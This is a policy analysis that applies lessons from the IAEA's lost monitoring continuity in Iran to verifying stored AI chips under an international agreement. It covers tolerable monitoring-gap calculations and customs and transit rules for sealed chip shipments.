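On 8 June 2022, the IAEA had 27 cameras in Iran to monitor the nuclear deal. Iran wrote that day that it would have them removed, along with the enrichment monitor and the flow meter. The next day, inspectors took down the cameras at the Tehran Research Centre and two workshops in Isfahan, and stored them and their recordings on site under IAEA seals.

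The IAEA reported that same day that, even if Iran returned fully to the deal, the agency could no longer have full confidence that Iran would have declared all the centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate it had produced since February 2021. Some reactors need heavy water to run, and ore concentrate is the raw material for enrichment. If the stored recordings stayed under seal and the equipment went back within three to four weeks, the agency might still be able to check whether Iran's declarations were consistent. After a longer interruption, it would need "significantly more stringent safeguards measures" to do so.

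The equipment was not reinstalled in time. In a joint statement in March 2023, Iran agreed to allow further monitoring on a voluntary basis, and in May inspectors installed cameras at workshops in Isfahan that made rotor tubes and bellows. By then the agency had gone about eleven months without footage from the workshops there, and the new cameras could not show what had happened during that time.

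Later IAEA reports no longer mention a way to recover continuity of knowledge. In *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (September 2025), the agency said it had lost continuity of knowledge of the production and current inventory of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate, and that "it will not be possible to restore" it.

Inspectors knew how many centrifuges Iran had installed in its declared plants. Just before the strikes of June 2025, the total was more than 20,000 across three plants. But inspectors could not know how many more Iran had made and kept elsewhere, and those would be the concern if Iran wanted a secret enrichment plant.

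### June 2025

Ordinary inspections of nuclear material continued, since they rest on Iran's safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and not on the 2015 deal. Inspectors were at the underground enrichment plant at Fordow on 10 June 2025 and at the pilot enrichment plant at Natanz on 11 June. So for more than four years after Iran stopped carrying out the deal, the IAEA had a good account of Iran's declared uranium but a poor one of its centrifuges.

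On 12 June the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on the morning of 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day and the visit never took place. The United States attacked three of the sites on 22 June, and the campaign ended two days later.

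A second IAEA report from September 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, describes how inspections stopped. The agency halted its fieldwork for safety reasons when the attacks began, and Iran agreed. By the end of June the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. The safety pause had become a refusal of access within three weeks, though the practical effect on inspectors was the same.

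On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to the agency that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, replied the same day that Iran had to declare any transfer of nuclear material out of a safeguarded facility. If the special measures included moving uranium, the agency's record of its location may have been out of date almost immediately.

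The IAEA has a much better record of how much enriched uranium Iran had. It estimated the total at 9,874.9 kilograms on 13 June, including 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent, a short step from the roughly 90 per cent that counts as weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the 60 per cent material, and the agency estimated the other 8 from Iran's information and how the plants had been running. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* noted that, by an IAEA yardstick, the 440.9 kilograms would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further.

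This baseline is about as good as an inspectorate could hope to have just before a war, but it only describes one day. Since then, the agency has had to rely mainly on commercial satellite images and open sources for the sites that the attacks damaged. In September 2025 it reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's current inventories of nuclear material, a loss that "urgently needs to be addressed". The report's next sentence described the loss for centrifuges as permanent, but the report did not describe the loss for nuclear material that way. The uranium presumably still exists, and inspectors who reach it can measure it again. A history of production is harder to recover than a stock, as a later section explains.

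### A partial return

The agency aims to check highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more) often enough to detect a diversion within a month, and at the end of July 2025 it told Iran that the check was overdue. The two sides reached an agreement in Cairo on 9 September. The November edition of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) sets out its terms. Inspections would resume at undamaged facilities with the usual advance notice. For damaged facilities, Iran would report "at the earliest possible time" on their condition and the material in them, and the two sides would then work out how inspectors could verify it.

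Iran let inspectors back into some undamaged facilities but did not send the report. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium stock, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. Araghchi argued that the resolution had disrupted cooperation, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

Some inspections continued even so. By 27 February 2026, the date of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), inspectors had visited every undamaged nuclear facility at least once since the strikes, except a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material. The agency accordingly narrowed its description of what it had lost. In September 2025 the description covered nuclear material in Iran generally, but from November it covered only the material at the damaged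 facilities.

Those facilities had held the most important material. In early February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite pictures showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20 and 60 per cent. The pictures couldn't show what the vehicles were carrying. The agency asked to check the inventory, and Iran answered that the tunnels had come under illegal attack and that nobody could expect normal safeguards in such circumstances.

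### War, referral and the report of November 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped its inspections a second time. Between then and early June, when it published *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), the agency was able to inspect only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

By June, some of the knowledge that inspectors had rebuilt over the winter had lapsed. In February the agency could confirm that, as of late December, nobody was reprocessing spent fuel (extracting plutonium from it) at two facilities in Tehran. In June it could no longer confirm this, although the 2025 strikes had not touched either building. In February it could not verify the size of the uranium stock at the damaged facilities, and by June it could not verify the size of the stock at all.

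*متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian news site Tabnak's Persian version of the IAEA's November report, describes a memorandum that Presidents Trump and Pezeshkian signed on 17 June. A final deal was to settle what would happen to the enriched uranium, with dilution inside Iran under IAEA supervision as one method. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

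On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The breach it reported was Iran's failure to account for traces of uranium at undeclared sites, according to The Straits Times, rather than the missing uranium or the lost recordings. The Board had already found that breach in June 2025 but delayed reporting it to give Iran more time, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran resolution to the IAEA Board of Governors* (2026). The September resolution also cited a June 2026 resolution that told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any action by the Security Council.

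The agency's next report is dated 13 November 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes its central finding that, because Iran has not cooperated, the agency cannot conclude "that there has been no diversion" of the material Iran had declared. The agency has not found that Iran diverted anything, but it cannot rule diversion out. Tabnak makes the same point in introducing the text.

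Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026) adds that the agency cannot say where 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium are either. The agency has also never seen the Isfahan plant that inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. It does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Because the agency has never verified anything at that plant, it has no continuity of knowledge to recover there.

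Grossi told the Security Council on 27 October that revisiting the Cairo agreement could help with the practical problems at the damaged sites. In the November report, he encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that at the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and repeated Grossi's view that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out.

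The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports Iran's most recent public answer, given on 29 November by its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami. He said that the agency could not demand inspections of sites under threat or attack while refusing to condemn the strikes on them. Grossi had told the Board on the first day of the bombing that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, and had cited resolutions that call such attacks a violation of the UN Charter, but Iran wants a formal condemnation. Savage Minds' newsletter article *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff* also reports Eslami as saying that Iran had suspended inspections as a wartime security measure and would have no problem with readmitting inspectors everywhere, as before the war.

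### Four ways of losing knowledge

The IAEA lost knowledge in Iran in four ways, and its prospects of recovery differ a good deal between them.

| Cause | What happened | What the agency lost | What it could hope to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld data | From February 2021, recordings stayed sealed in Iran | Current knowledge of production | Everything on the recordings, if they survived and Iran released them |
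| Destroyed data | Karaj, June 2021 | Part of the record of rotor and bellows production | A check of Iran's declarations for consistency, but not the record itself |
| Removed equipment | June 2022 | Any record of production after that date | At first a consistency check, if the equipment returned within weeks; later nothing |
| Refused access | Damaged sites, from July 2025 | The amount, form and location of the enriched uranium | The current stock, from an Iranian report and inspections |

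The lasting harm to the IAEA's knowledge depended more on whether evidence still existed than on how violent the event was. In June 2022 inspectors themselves took down the cameras, packed them away and sealed the recordings. Nobody has been able to restore the knowledge the agency lost as a result, because there is no footage of the workshops from the period without cameras. The 2025 bombing wrecked enrichment plants, but the agency may still recover much of what it knew about the uranium, because inspectors can examine uranium stored in a tunnel later.

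The causes also made each other worse. The sealed recordings from 2021 and 2022 were most useful as part of an unbroken series, so they lost much of their value when the series ended. They may no longer exist. Inspectors had left some of them at the Tehran Research Centre and at workshops in Isfahan, and the June 2025 strikes hit a building at the centre and a centrifuge workshop in Isfahan. The IAEA listed this damage in September 2025 but did not mention the recordings.

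### What carries over to chips

The 2021 understanding would be a tempting compromise for a chip agreement in trouble, because the cameras stay on and the host doesn't have to share the recordings yet. But the only copy stays in the host's territory, where the host can withhold it and a fire or a missile can destroy it. Keeping an encrypted copy in a third country would prevent the recordings from being lost that way. If the host and the inspectorate each held part of the key, the host could be sure that nobody would view the recordings early. The host could still refuse to hand over its part, so the agreement would need to specify when it must do so.

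The centrifuge workshops correspond to the factories that make and package AI chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues proposes monitoring new chips from fabrication onwards, and Iran shows why that matters even for verifying stored chips. If monitoring at a packaging plant lapsed for a year, inspectors could find nothing wrong with any crate in any declared store and still not know how many chips the country had. The IAEA likewise knew about 20,000 installed centrifuges in Iran but not how many others there were.

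A country that hosts AI chips may also come to share Iran's fear of inspections. Savage Minds reports Iran's argument that pressing for inspections during a war is a way of gathering intelligence for further attacks. Governments will know that a register of where they keep their most powerful computers could help an enemy plan air strikes. Small lapses can add to the suspicion. In May 2025, two IAEA inspectors mistakenly took pages describing the interior of the Fordow plant back to Vienna. The agency returned the pages within two weeks and denied any breach of confidentiality, but it reports that Iran withdrew its acceptance of both inspectors.

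An agreement could settle in advance how inspections resume after an attack, including who reports first, on what, and by when. The IAEA and Iran had to negotiate these terms afterwards. They took almost three months to reach the Cairo agreement, which lasted ten weeks.

Other features of the case don't apply to chips. A chip register has no real equivalent of the 8 kilograms that the agency had estimated but not verified. Inspectors might also recognise enrolled chips after a gap, whereas they can't identify uranium by serial number once someone has emptied it into a different cylinder.

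Finding missing chips, however, would resolve less than finding missing uranium. If inspectors reached the Isfahan tunnels and measured all 440.9 kilograms at the same enrichment as before, that would resolve most of the Board's concerns about the material. If inspectors found 1,000 missing H100s in their crates, they still would not know whether someone had used the chips in the meantime.

Iran is also an extreme case, because a dispute over undeclared sites was already years old when the first of two wars began. It shows how continuity fails between parties who deeply distrust each other, but it provides little evidence of how often a cooperative host and an inspectorate manage to repair an ordinary equipment failure. Iran would also have to enrich its uranium further to reach weapons grade, while chips need only electricity, cooling and a network before someone can use them, so a gap of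 a few weeks could be more serious for a chip inspectorate than it was for the IAEA.

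## How long can a sealed store go unwatched?

How much harm a monitoring gap can do depends on what the host could finish before anyone noticed and stopped it. The IAEA therefore sets its deadlines for nuclear material by estimating how quickly a state could turn each material into part of a weapon. The same reasoning applies to chips, but the deadlines are shorter, and for a large store there may be no safe gap.

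### The IAEA's deadlines

The IAEA defines "conversion time" as the time a state would need to turn a nuclear material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. Plutonium metal needs little more than shaping, while used reactor fuel needs chemical separation and natural uranium needs enrichment or irradiation in a reactor. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA said that the longest acceptable delay between a diversion and its detection should roughly match the conversion time, and it set three "timeliness goals" on that basis. The table lists these goals and the significant quantity of each material.

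| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, uranium-233 or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or uranium-233; 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
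| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months | 1 year |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built every plant it needs, practised on dummy components and finished the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. The IAEA allowed itself longer deadlines only in states where it had concluded there was no undeclared material or activity. In the 2022 edition, it kept the conversion times but dropped the three goals from its chapter on safeguards concepts, because it now decides state by state how often to check. The one-month check on highly enriched uranium was still in use in Iran in 2025.

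The two right-hand columns match only loosely. A state could turn stolen plutonium metal into bomb parts in ten days, so a monthly check might come almost three weeks too late. The conversion time excludes transport and final assembly, which gives the agency some extra time, but the goals include no time for governments to react.

People inside the IAEA safeguards system have long disagreed about how much early detection matters. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) reported that many member states cared more about assurance that nobody had diverted material than about deterring diversion through early detection. In 2000, the agency fully met its own goals at only 85 per cent of the facilities that held plutonium, highly enriched uranium or similar material, according to FDD (2017), a Washington think tank.

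Critics also dispute the quantities. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large. It also points out that 375 kilograms of 20 per cent enriched uranium can count as a single significant quantity, although further enrichment would turn it into about 80 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, or roughly three significant quantities.

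The deadline for chips depends on how many there are, whereas a state with ten times as much plutonium would not finish its first bomb ten times sooner. No fixed number of chips can therefore serve as the equivalent of the 8 kilograms used for plutonium.

### A formula for chips

The longest tolerable gap depends on three times:

- C, the time the host needs to remove the chips, move them, install them and complete a forbidden training run
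- E, the time the inspectorate needs to evaluate an alarm
- R, the time the parties need to respond in a way that stops the run

The longest tolerable gap between observations is C − E − R. In the worst case, the host starts emptying the store just after the last reliable observation, and inspectors find the chips missing at the next one. They then spend E days establishing that this is not a clerical error, and the parties need another R days to act. The gap and these two delays must together fit within C. These steps resemble those in a 1989 US assessment of how to verify START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The assessment separated collecting information, judging how much a violation matters and having countermeasures ready in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses that assessment as a model for AI.

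The length of the run is the easiest time to estimate. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed, a run of 10^24 operations (the draft's limit) takes about 29,000 chip-days. That is 29 days on 1,000 chips or 3 days on 10,000. The other times in the table are assumptions chosen to show how the formula works.

| Days | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 10,000 chips, hidden site ready |
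|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Move | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Install | 14 | 14 | 1 |
| Run | 29 | 3 | 3 |
| C (total) | 46 | 20 | 7 |
| E (evaluate) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| R (respond) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Longest tolerable gap | 33 | 7 | −6 |

An inspectorate could leave 1,000 chips unobserved for about a month but 10,000 for only a week. Parties update the draft's register every 90 days, which is much too slow for checking on either store. A host could empty the 1,000-chip store the day after an update and finish the run in half the time left before the next one.

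The tolerable gap is negative when the host has a hidden site ready, because the host needs 7 days and the other side needs 13 to respond. Even constant watching would not be enough, since an alarm raised as the first crate moved would come too late. On these inputs, the tolerable gap reaches zero at about 3,200 chips. For larger stores, the parties have to slow the host down or speed up the response to an alarm.

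The run time of 29 days is longer than the 12 days given earlier for the same 1,000 chips because the earlier figure used the draft's estimate of their speed. Scher and colleagues write that 16 H100s would take around a week to perform 10^22 operations, which implies almost the full rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 per cent of that speed, the same work would take 18 days. A host could match the draft's estimate by training in 8-bit arithmetic at half the rated 8-bit speed, because an H100 can perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones and the draft counts both towards the limit. The tolerable gap for 1,000 chips would then fall from 33 days to 16.

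### Installation and response

Allowing 14 days for installation means trusting that the host has not already prepared a hidden site. A chip inspectorate that followed the IAEA's convention would instead assume that the site already existed, that the host had tested it and that only the chips were missing. This is the one-day case, which still leaves a gap of 20 days for 1,000 chips but none for 10,000.

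Ten thousand H100s draw up to 7 megawatts before counting the servers around them or the cooling, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site of that size. That supports the longer figure of 14 days, but the host could instead spread the chips over ten smaller halls and train across them. The inspectorate should therefore use 14 days only where it has positive evidence that no site is ready for the chips, much as the IAEA relaxes its deadlines only after reaching a conclusion about the whole state.

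The ten days for a response may be even more optimistic. The response has to stop the run, for example by cutting off the site's power or seizing the chips, so a critical resolution would not count. In the draft, an Executive Council approves challenge inspections (visits to a suspect site at another party's request). The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and takes active decisions by consensus. On a plain reading, either could block an inspection of its own sites. The IAEA's Board found Iran in breach in June 2025 but did not report the breach to the Security Council until September 2026. For 1,000 chips that take 14 days to install, no gap in monitoring is tolerable once the response takes more than 43 days.

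Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers a different response, in which the wronged country restarts its own paused AI development. He models a pause between a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. The leader stays safe if detection and response together take less time than the follower would need to catch up by cheating. In his example, the follower would need 12 months when the pause begins, 8.6 months a year later and 5.7 months after two years. The catch-up time shrinks because both countries keep adding computing capacity while their AI systems do not advance. Detecting a violation within ten months would therefore be soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year later.

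These numbers come from an illustrative scenario, not a forecast, and they cover whole national programmes rather than a single store. They are still a good reason to put an expiry date on any inspection interval.

Gan's model also shows that inspections can deter cheating without reliably preventing it. With his assumed payoffs, a 32 per cent chance of catching a violation in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. The IAEA has accepted similar odds in some of its work. Its 2001 glossary lists 90 per cent and 20 per cent as the standard detection probabilities for planning how many items to measure. Scher and colleagues, however, want to ensure that nobody ever builds superintelligence. An agreement with that aim has to prevent cheating, not just deter it, and C − E − R is based on that stricter standard.

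### Shorter and cheaper runs

The draft also forbids some training runs smaller than 10^24 operations. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as "post-training", for which the limit is ten times lower, at 10^23. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the main limit by mid-2025. Many of those are free to download, and a host could start from one. On 1,000 chips, reaching the lower limit would take about 3 days instead of 29, and the tolerable gap would fall from 33 days to 7, even with 14 days allowed for installation. Under the draft as written, the better figures are therefore 7 days for a store of 1,000 chips and about 4 days for one of 10,000.

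Better algorithms also shorten the gap, because they make the same stored chips more useful to a cheat every year. If developers learned to train an equally capable model with half the computation, a full run on 1,000 chips would take about 14 days and the gap would fall to about 18 days. For this reason Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests updating computing thresholds as algorithms improve. The draft has a procedure for urgent cases in which the head of its technical body can change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The inspection interval would have to change on the same day, which is easier if the agreement contains the formula rather than only a number of days.

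Newer chips are simpler to deal with if inspectors count H100-equivalents rather than boxes. If a new model is four times as fast as an H100, a store of 1,000 counts as 4,000 H100-equivalents, and a gap of 11 days is long enough for a full run.

Some harmful uses need too little computation for any inspection interval to catch. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis which found that about half of the technical innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large language models, had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 operations, to develop. A stolen stock of 1,000 chips could perform that much computation in 42 minutes. But eight chips could do it in under four days, and the draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside declared facilities, so a researcher with a forbidden idea would have little reason to steal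 chips from a sealed store. Scher proposes other methods for these cases, such as protection for whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Inspectors should base C on the smallest forbidden job that cannot be done without the stored chips.

### Several stores and several gaps

Suppose a host keeps 10,000 chips in ten stores of 1,000. Considered separately, each store could go unobserved for 33 days before a full run became possible. But if the host empties all ten in the same week, it has 10,000 chips, so the stores can go unobserved for only 7 days. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) gives the general rule that inspectors have to monitor every combination of chips that exceeds the threshold.

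Staggering the visits helps, but it can still leave too long a gap. If inspectors visit one store every three days in a fixed order, they see each store every 30 days. A host that knows the order can empty the five stores visited most recently and have 18 days before inspectors return to any of them. The tolerable gap for 5,000 chips is about 10 days. An unpredictable order is better because the host can't tell which stores will stay unvisited, but five stores could still go unvisited for too long by chance. Only a shorter interval or seals that report remotely would rule that out.

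The stolen chips could be spread across several sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that some training methods don't need the sites to stay in step, so the run continues if one drops out. This affects R in the formula, because the parties may have to shut down most of the sites before the run stops. The paper recommends coordinated inspections of suspected sites, and adds that finding even one can produce evidence about the rest.

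Visits alone could hardly be frequent enough. A single store that can go unwatched for at most 7 days would need 52 visits a year, while the paper's precedent for short-notice inspections, an arrangement between the United States and Russia, provides for 18 a year.

A host might instead use many short gaps. A training run can save its progress and resume on other chips, so the host could train on one store's chips during a gap there, put them back, and continue on another store's chips during the next gap. The host would have to defeat the seals each time, but the formula does not capture this risk because it assumes that inspectors return to find chips missing. The IAEA similarly distinguishes "abrupt" diversion, where a state takes a significant quantity at once, from "protracted" diversion, where it accumulates one in small amounts. The draft forbids moving small unmonitored stocks from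 site to site to defeat monitoring, but it has no matching rule against using gaps at one store after another.

The inspectorate could keep a running total of unwatched chip-days across all the host's stores. For each gap, it would multiply the number of chips by the days during which no seal, camera or power meter supported the claim that they were unused. Ten three-day gaps at stores of 1,000 chips add up to 30,000 chip-days, which is enough for a full forbidden run, even though each gap was well within the limit. The total overstates the danger when the host has to move the chips out and back, because packing would take up much of a three-day gap. It hardly overstates the danger if the chips are still in racks with live power.

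### Ways to lengthen the gap

The simplest measure is to keep fewer chips in each store. With 250 chips, a full run takes 116 days and the tolerable gap grows to 120 days. This works only if the host can't empty several stores unnoticed at once, and it conflicts with the draft's instruction to parties not to spread their chips over more places than inspectors can monitor. One large store is also easier to guard continuously. If inspectors don't trust the host, a large store with several independent monitoring devices seems better, because small stores lose their advantage if the host can disable the monitoring at all of them together.

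Disabling the power supply matters most where chips stay in their racks. The draft allows this because the operator of an existing data centre may only have to switch the chips off. The host could then restart them without packing, transporting or installing anything. If reconnecting takes a day, the tolerable gap is 17 days for 1,000 chips and −9 days for 10,000. If inspectors have the building's transformers removed and the host needs 30 days to replace them, the tolerable gap grows by less than 29 days, because the host can take the chips to another site if that is quicker. Removing the building's power therefore makes the racks only about as safe as crates in a bare warehouse.

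Removing parts from the servers protects against both routes, because the chips are then useless at the hidden site too. Inspectors could take out the boards that connect the eight chips in each server and seal them in another country. If the host needed 30 days to replace the boards, the gap for 10,000 chips with a hidden site ready would go from −6 days to 24. The part must be one the host can't stockpile in advance, which excludes cables and ordinary power supplies. The inspectorate would also have a second inventory to guard, and opening the servers to remove parts would create a chance to tamper with them.

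The parties can also shorten E and R. Each day they save adds a day to the gap at every store. If inspectors could evaluate an alarm in one day instead of three, and the parties had agreed in advance on a response that took three days instead of ten, the gap for 10,000 chips with a hidden site ready would rise from −6 days to 3 days. This requires no new equipment, but the host would have to agree beforehand to measures against itself.

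### Inspection intervals and camera outages

The tolerable gap limits the time between reliable observations, which can be shorter than the time between inspections. If an electronic seal sends an authentic report every day, the last reliable observation is never more than a day old. Inspectors might then visit a store with a 7-day limit only every two or three months, mainly to check the equipment and the crates. If the store has only metal seals, inspectors learn nothing between visits, so the time between visits has to be shorter than the tolerable gap. The days that the seals spend at the laboratory count towards E.

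A camera outage needs a tighter limit than the interval between inspections. That interval is set for a store where everything works, and the inspectorate can keep the date of its next visit secret, but a host can cause an outage and choose when it starts. Inspectors also need time to reach the store. The draft suggests that they should be able to reach any large cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. If the whole journey and a check of the seals take two days, an outage at a store with a 7-day limit can last at most five days before inspectors have to set out. If the journey and check would take up the whole limit or more, backup equipment has to take over at once, or an inspector has to live near the store.

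These limits apply when the outage removes the last reliable evidence. If the electronic seals keep reporting, camera repairs can wait longer. If the seals also stop reporting, the inspectorate should count the time from the last authentic report and send an inspector immediately. It already knows that something is wrong, so it can start its evaluation while the inspector is travelling. A theft between routine visits would give it no such warning.

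The agreement's rules on breaches, not either limit, determine how long the host gets to make repairs. The three to four weeks that the IAEA mentioned for Iran in June 2022 were a different kind of limit, because they concerned the usefulness of the agency's records, not how fast Iran could build a weapon.

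## What can customs officers and transit states do to a sealed shipment?

A limit on monitoring gaps is of little use if inspectors can't get to the chips. Inspectors have agreed rights of access at a declared store, but a consignment that crosses a border has to go through customs. It may also cross a transit state, a country that is neither the sender nor the receiver and may not have joined the chip agreement. Customs officers there can still lawfully stop the lorry, cut the seals and open the crates.

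### Why a state outside the agreement may open a crate

A state has authority over goods on its territory, and a treaty binds only the states that accept it. Customs officers can generally examine any goods that enter their country, including those only passing through, to check that they match their declaration and break no local law. Officers can treat an inspectorate's seal as ordinary packaging unless national law or a treaty gives it some status.

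Malaysia already uses these powers on AI chips. In 2025 it began to require permits for the export, transit and transhipment of high-performance chips of US origin. On 15 October 2026, officers inspecting the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $12.2 million, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). The servers, declared as electric components, had come from one Asian country and were bound for another. In June, officers had seized 72 servers declared as "computer components" at the same airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. Both cases involved suspected smuggling, but an honest consignment could break the same law, because a chip inspectorate's approval of a transfer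 is not a Malaysian permit.

The main limit on such powers is Article V of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty. The WTO's *Article V Freedom of Transit* gives the text and its drafting history. Members must let goods from other members cross their territory by the most convenient routes, without distinguishing by origin, destination or owner. They may require the goods to be entered at a customs house but may not impose "unnecessary delays or restrictions". The rule covers air cargo and journeys between two points in one country that pass through another, so it would apply to lorries taking chips through Canada from Alaska to a storage site in Washington State.

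Article V of GATT gives sealed chips only limited protection. It doesn't mention opening containers, and it bans only unnecessary delays, so an officer with grounds for suspicion can argue that a delay was necessary. The ban also doesn't apply when someone has failed to comply with customs law, for example by making a false declaration. GATT's drafters thought its separate security exceptions would let a state suspend or divert transit. They disagreed about whether freedom of transit covered goods sent to a bonded warehouse with no final destination, and left the question open. A party should therefore choose the destination store before shipping its chips, instead of sending them to a regional hub to wait.

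Enforcement is also slow. Only a government can bring a WTO complaint, and a ruling a year or two later would not help inspectors find out what happened inside a crate.

### Sealed lorries under the TIR Convention

The TIR Convention of 1975 gives sealed goods more specific protection. It lets a lorry cross several borders with one set of customs papers, called a carnet, and one set of customs seals. Customs officers at the place of departure check the load against its list and seal the vehicle or container. If the seals are intact, officers along the route normally accept them and do not examine the goods. They can add seals of their own, set a time limit for the crossing and prescribe a route. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *TIR Convention* (1983) contains an early text of the convention, which the parties have since amended.

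The seals are only useful if nobody can get round them. The convention's annexes, reproduced in Tax-Fin-Lex's *Dodatki 1-8 h Konvenciji TIR 1975*, require that the load compartment have no hidden spaces and that nobody can add or remove goods without breaking the seal or leaving obvious traces. Inspectors want a chip crate to meet much the same requirements.

Officers may still examine the load "in exceptional cases", particularly when they suspect an irregularity. If they do, they must record on the carnet the new seals and the checks they made. That record would help a chip inspectorate tell an acknowledged opening from an unexplained one. But the convention doesn't specify how detailed the record must be, and inspectors couldn't tell from an entry such as "load examined, new seal fitted" which crates the officers had touched.

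The convention protects customs seals but not a chip inspectorate's own seals. However, the customs office of departure can let authorised persons attach customs seals under its responsibility. If it authorised the inspectors, their seal on the lorry's doors could count as a customs seal in every TIR country on the route. The seals on the individual crates would still have no special status.

If the route crosses a country outside the convention, the TIR procedure stops at its border and resumes on the far side if the seals are still intact. Inside that country, only local law and, if it is a WTO member, Article V protect the load.

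### Opening, detention, covert access and substitution

A border stop can damage what inspectors know in four ways.

| Threat | Claims it damages | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful opening | For the opened crate: same chips, unaltered and unused; present, until a recount | A broken seal, usually a customs record and a new customs seal |
| Detention | The first four, until inspectors can check the seals; none afterwards if the seals pass | Customs papers, dates in the custody record, the electronic seals' logs |
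| Covert access | Unaltered above all; also same chips and unused | Whatever the intruder failed to hide, such as a logged opening or a repaired crate wall |
| Substitution | All five, because the original chips are now undeclared chips somewhere else | Possibly a damaged seal or a changed weight; the count and the labels may look right |

A long **detention** turns a journey into unmonitored storage, even if nobody touches the crates, because inspectors have no right to visit a customs warehouse in a country outside the agreement. The earlier calculation gave a tolerable gap of 7 days for 1,000 chips. It was based on the draft's limit of 10^23 operations for further training of an existing model and on allowing the host 14 days to install the chips. A permit dispute could easily last longer than 7 days. Unless the electronic seals report remotely, the inspectorate can't read their logs until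 customs releases the crates.

Recent events in China show how large a hold can become. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that customs teams had begun strict checks on chip shipments at major ports, although Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Deccan Chronicle, *China Steps Up Customs Crackdown on Nvidia AI Chips*). The checks first targeted two Nvidia chips designed to comply with US export rules, then expanded to all advanced chips that breach those rules (The Standard, *China tightens checks on Nvidia AI chips at major ports FT reports*). In January 2026, the same week Washington approved the export of Nvidia's H200 to China, Chinese customs authorities told customs agents that the chip could not enter the country, according to sources cited in The Business Times' *China’s customs agents are told Nvidia’s H200 chips not permitted*.

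*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, from CNA, cites two unnamed people for the figure of about 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong by November, while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. Hong Kong has its own customs service. An H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as an H100, so 600,000 of them running together could reach the draft's prohibited 10^24 operations in roughly 70 minutes. Nobody could assemble such a cluster quickly, but under an agreement a stock of that size would need monitoring from its first day in the warehouse. An ordinary trade decision could create such a stock without wrongdoing by the sender, the carrier or the warehouse.

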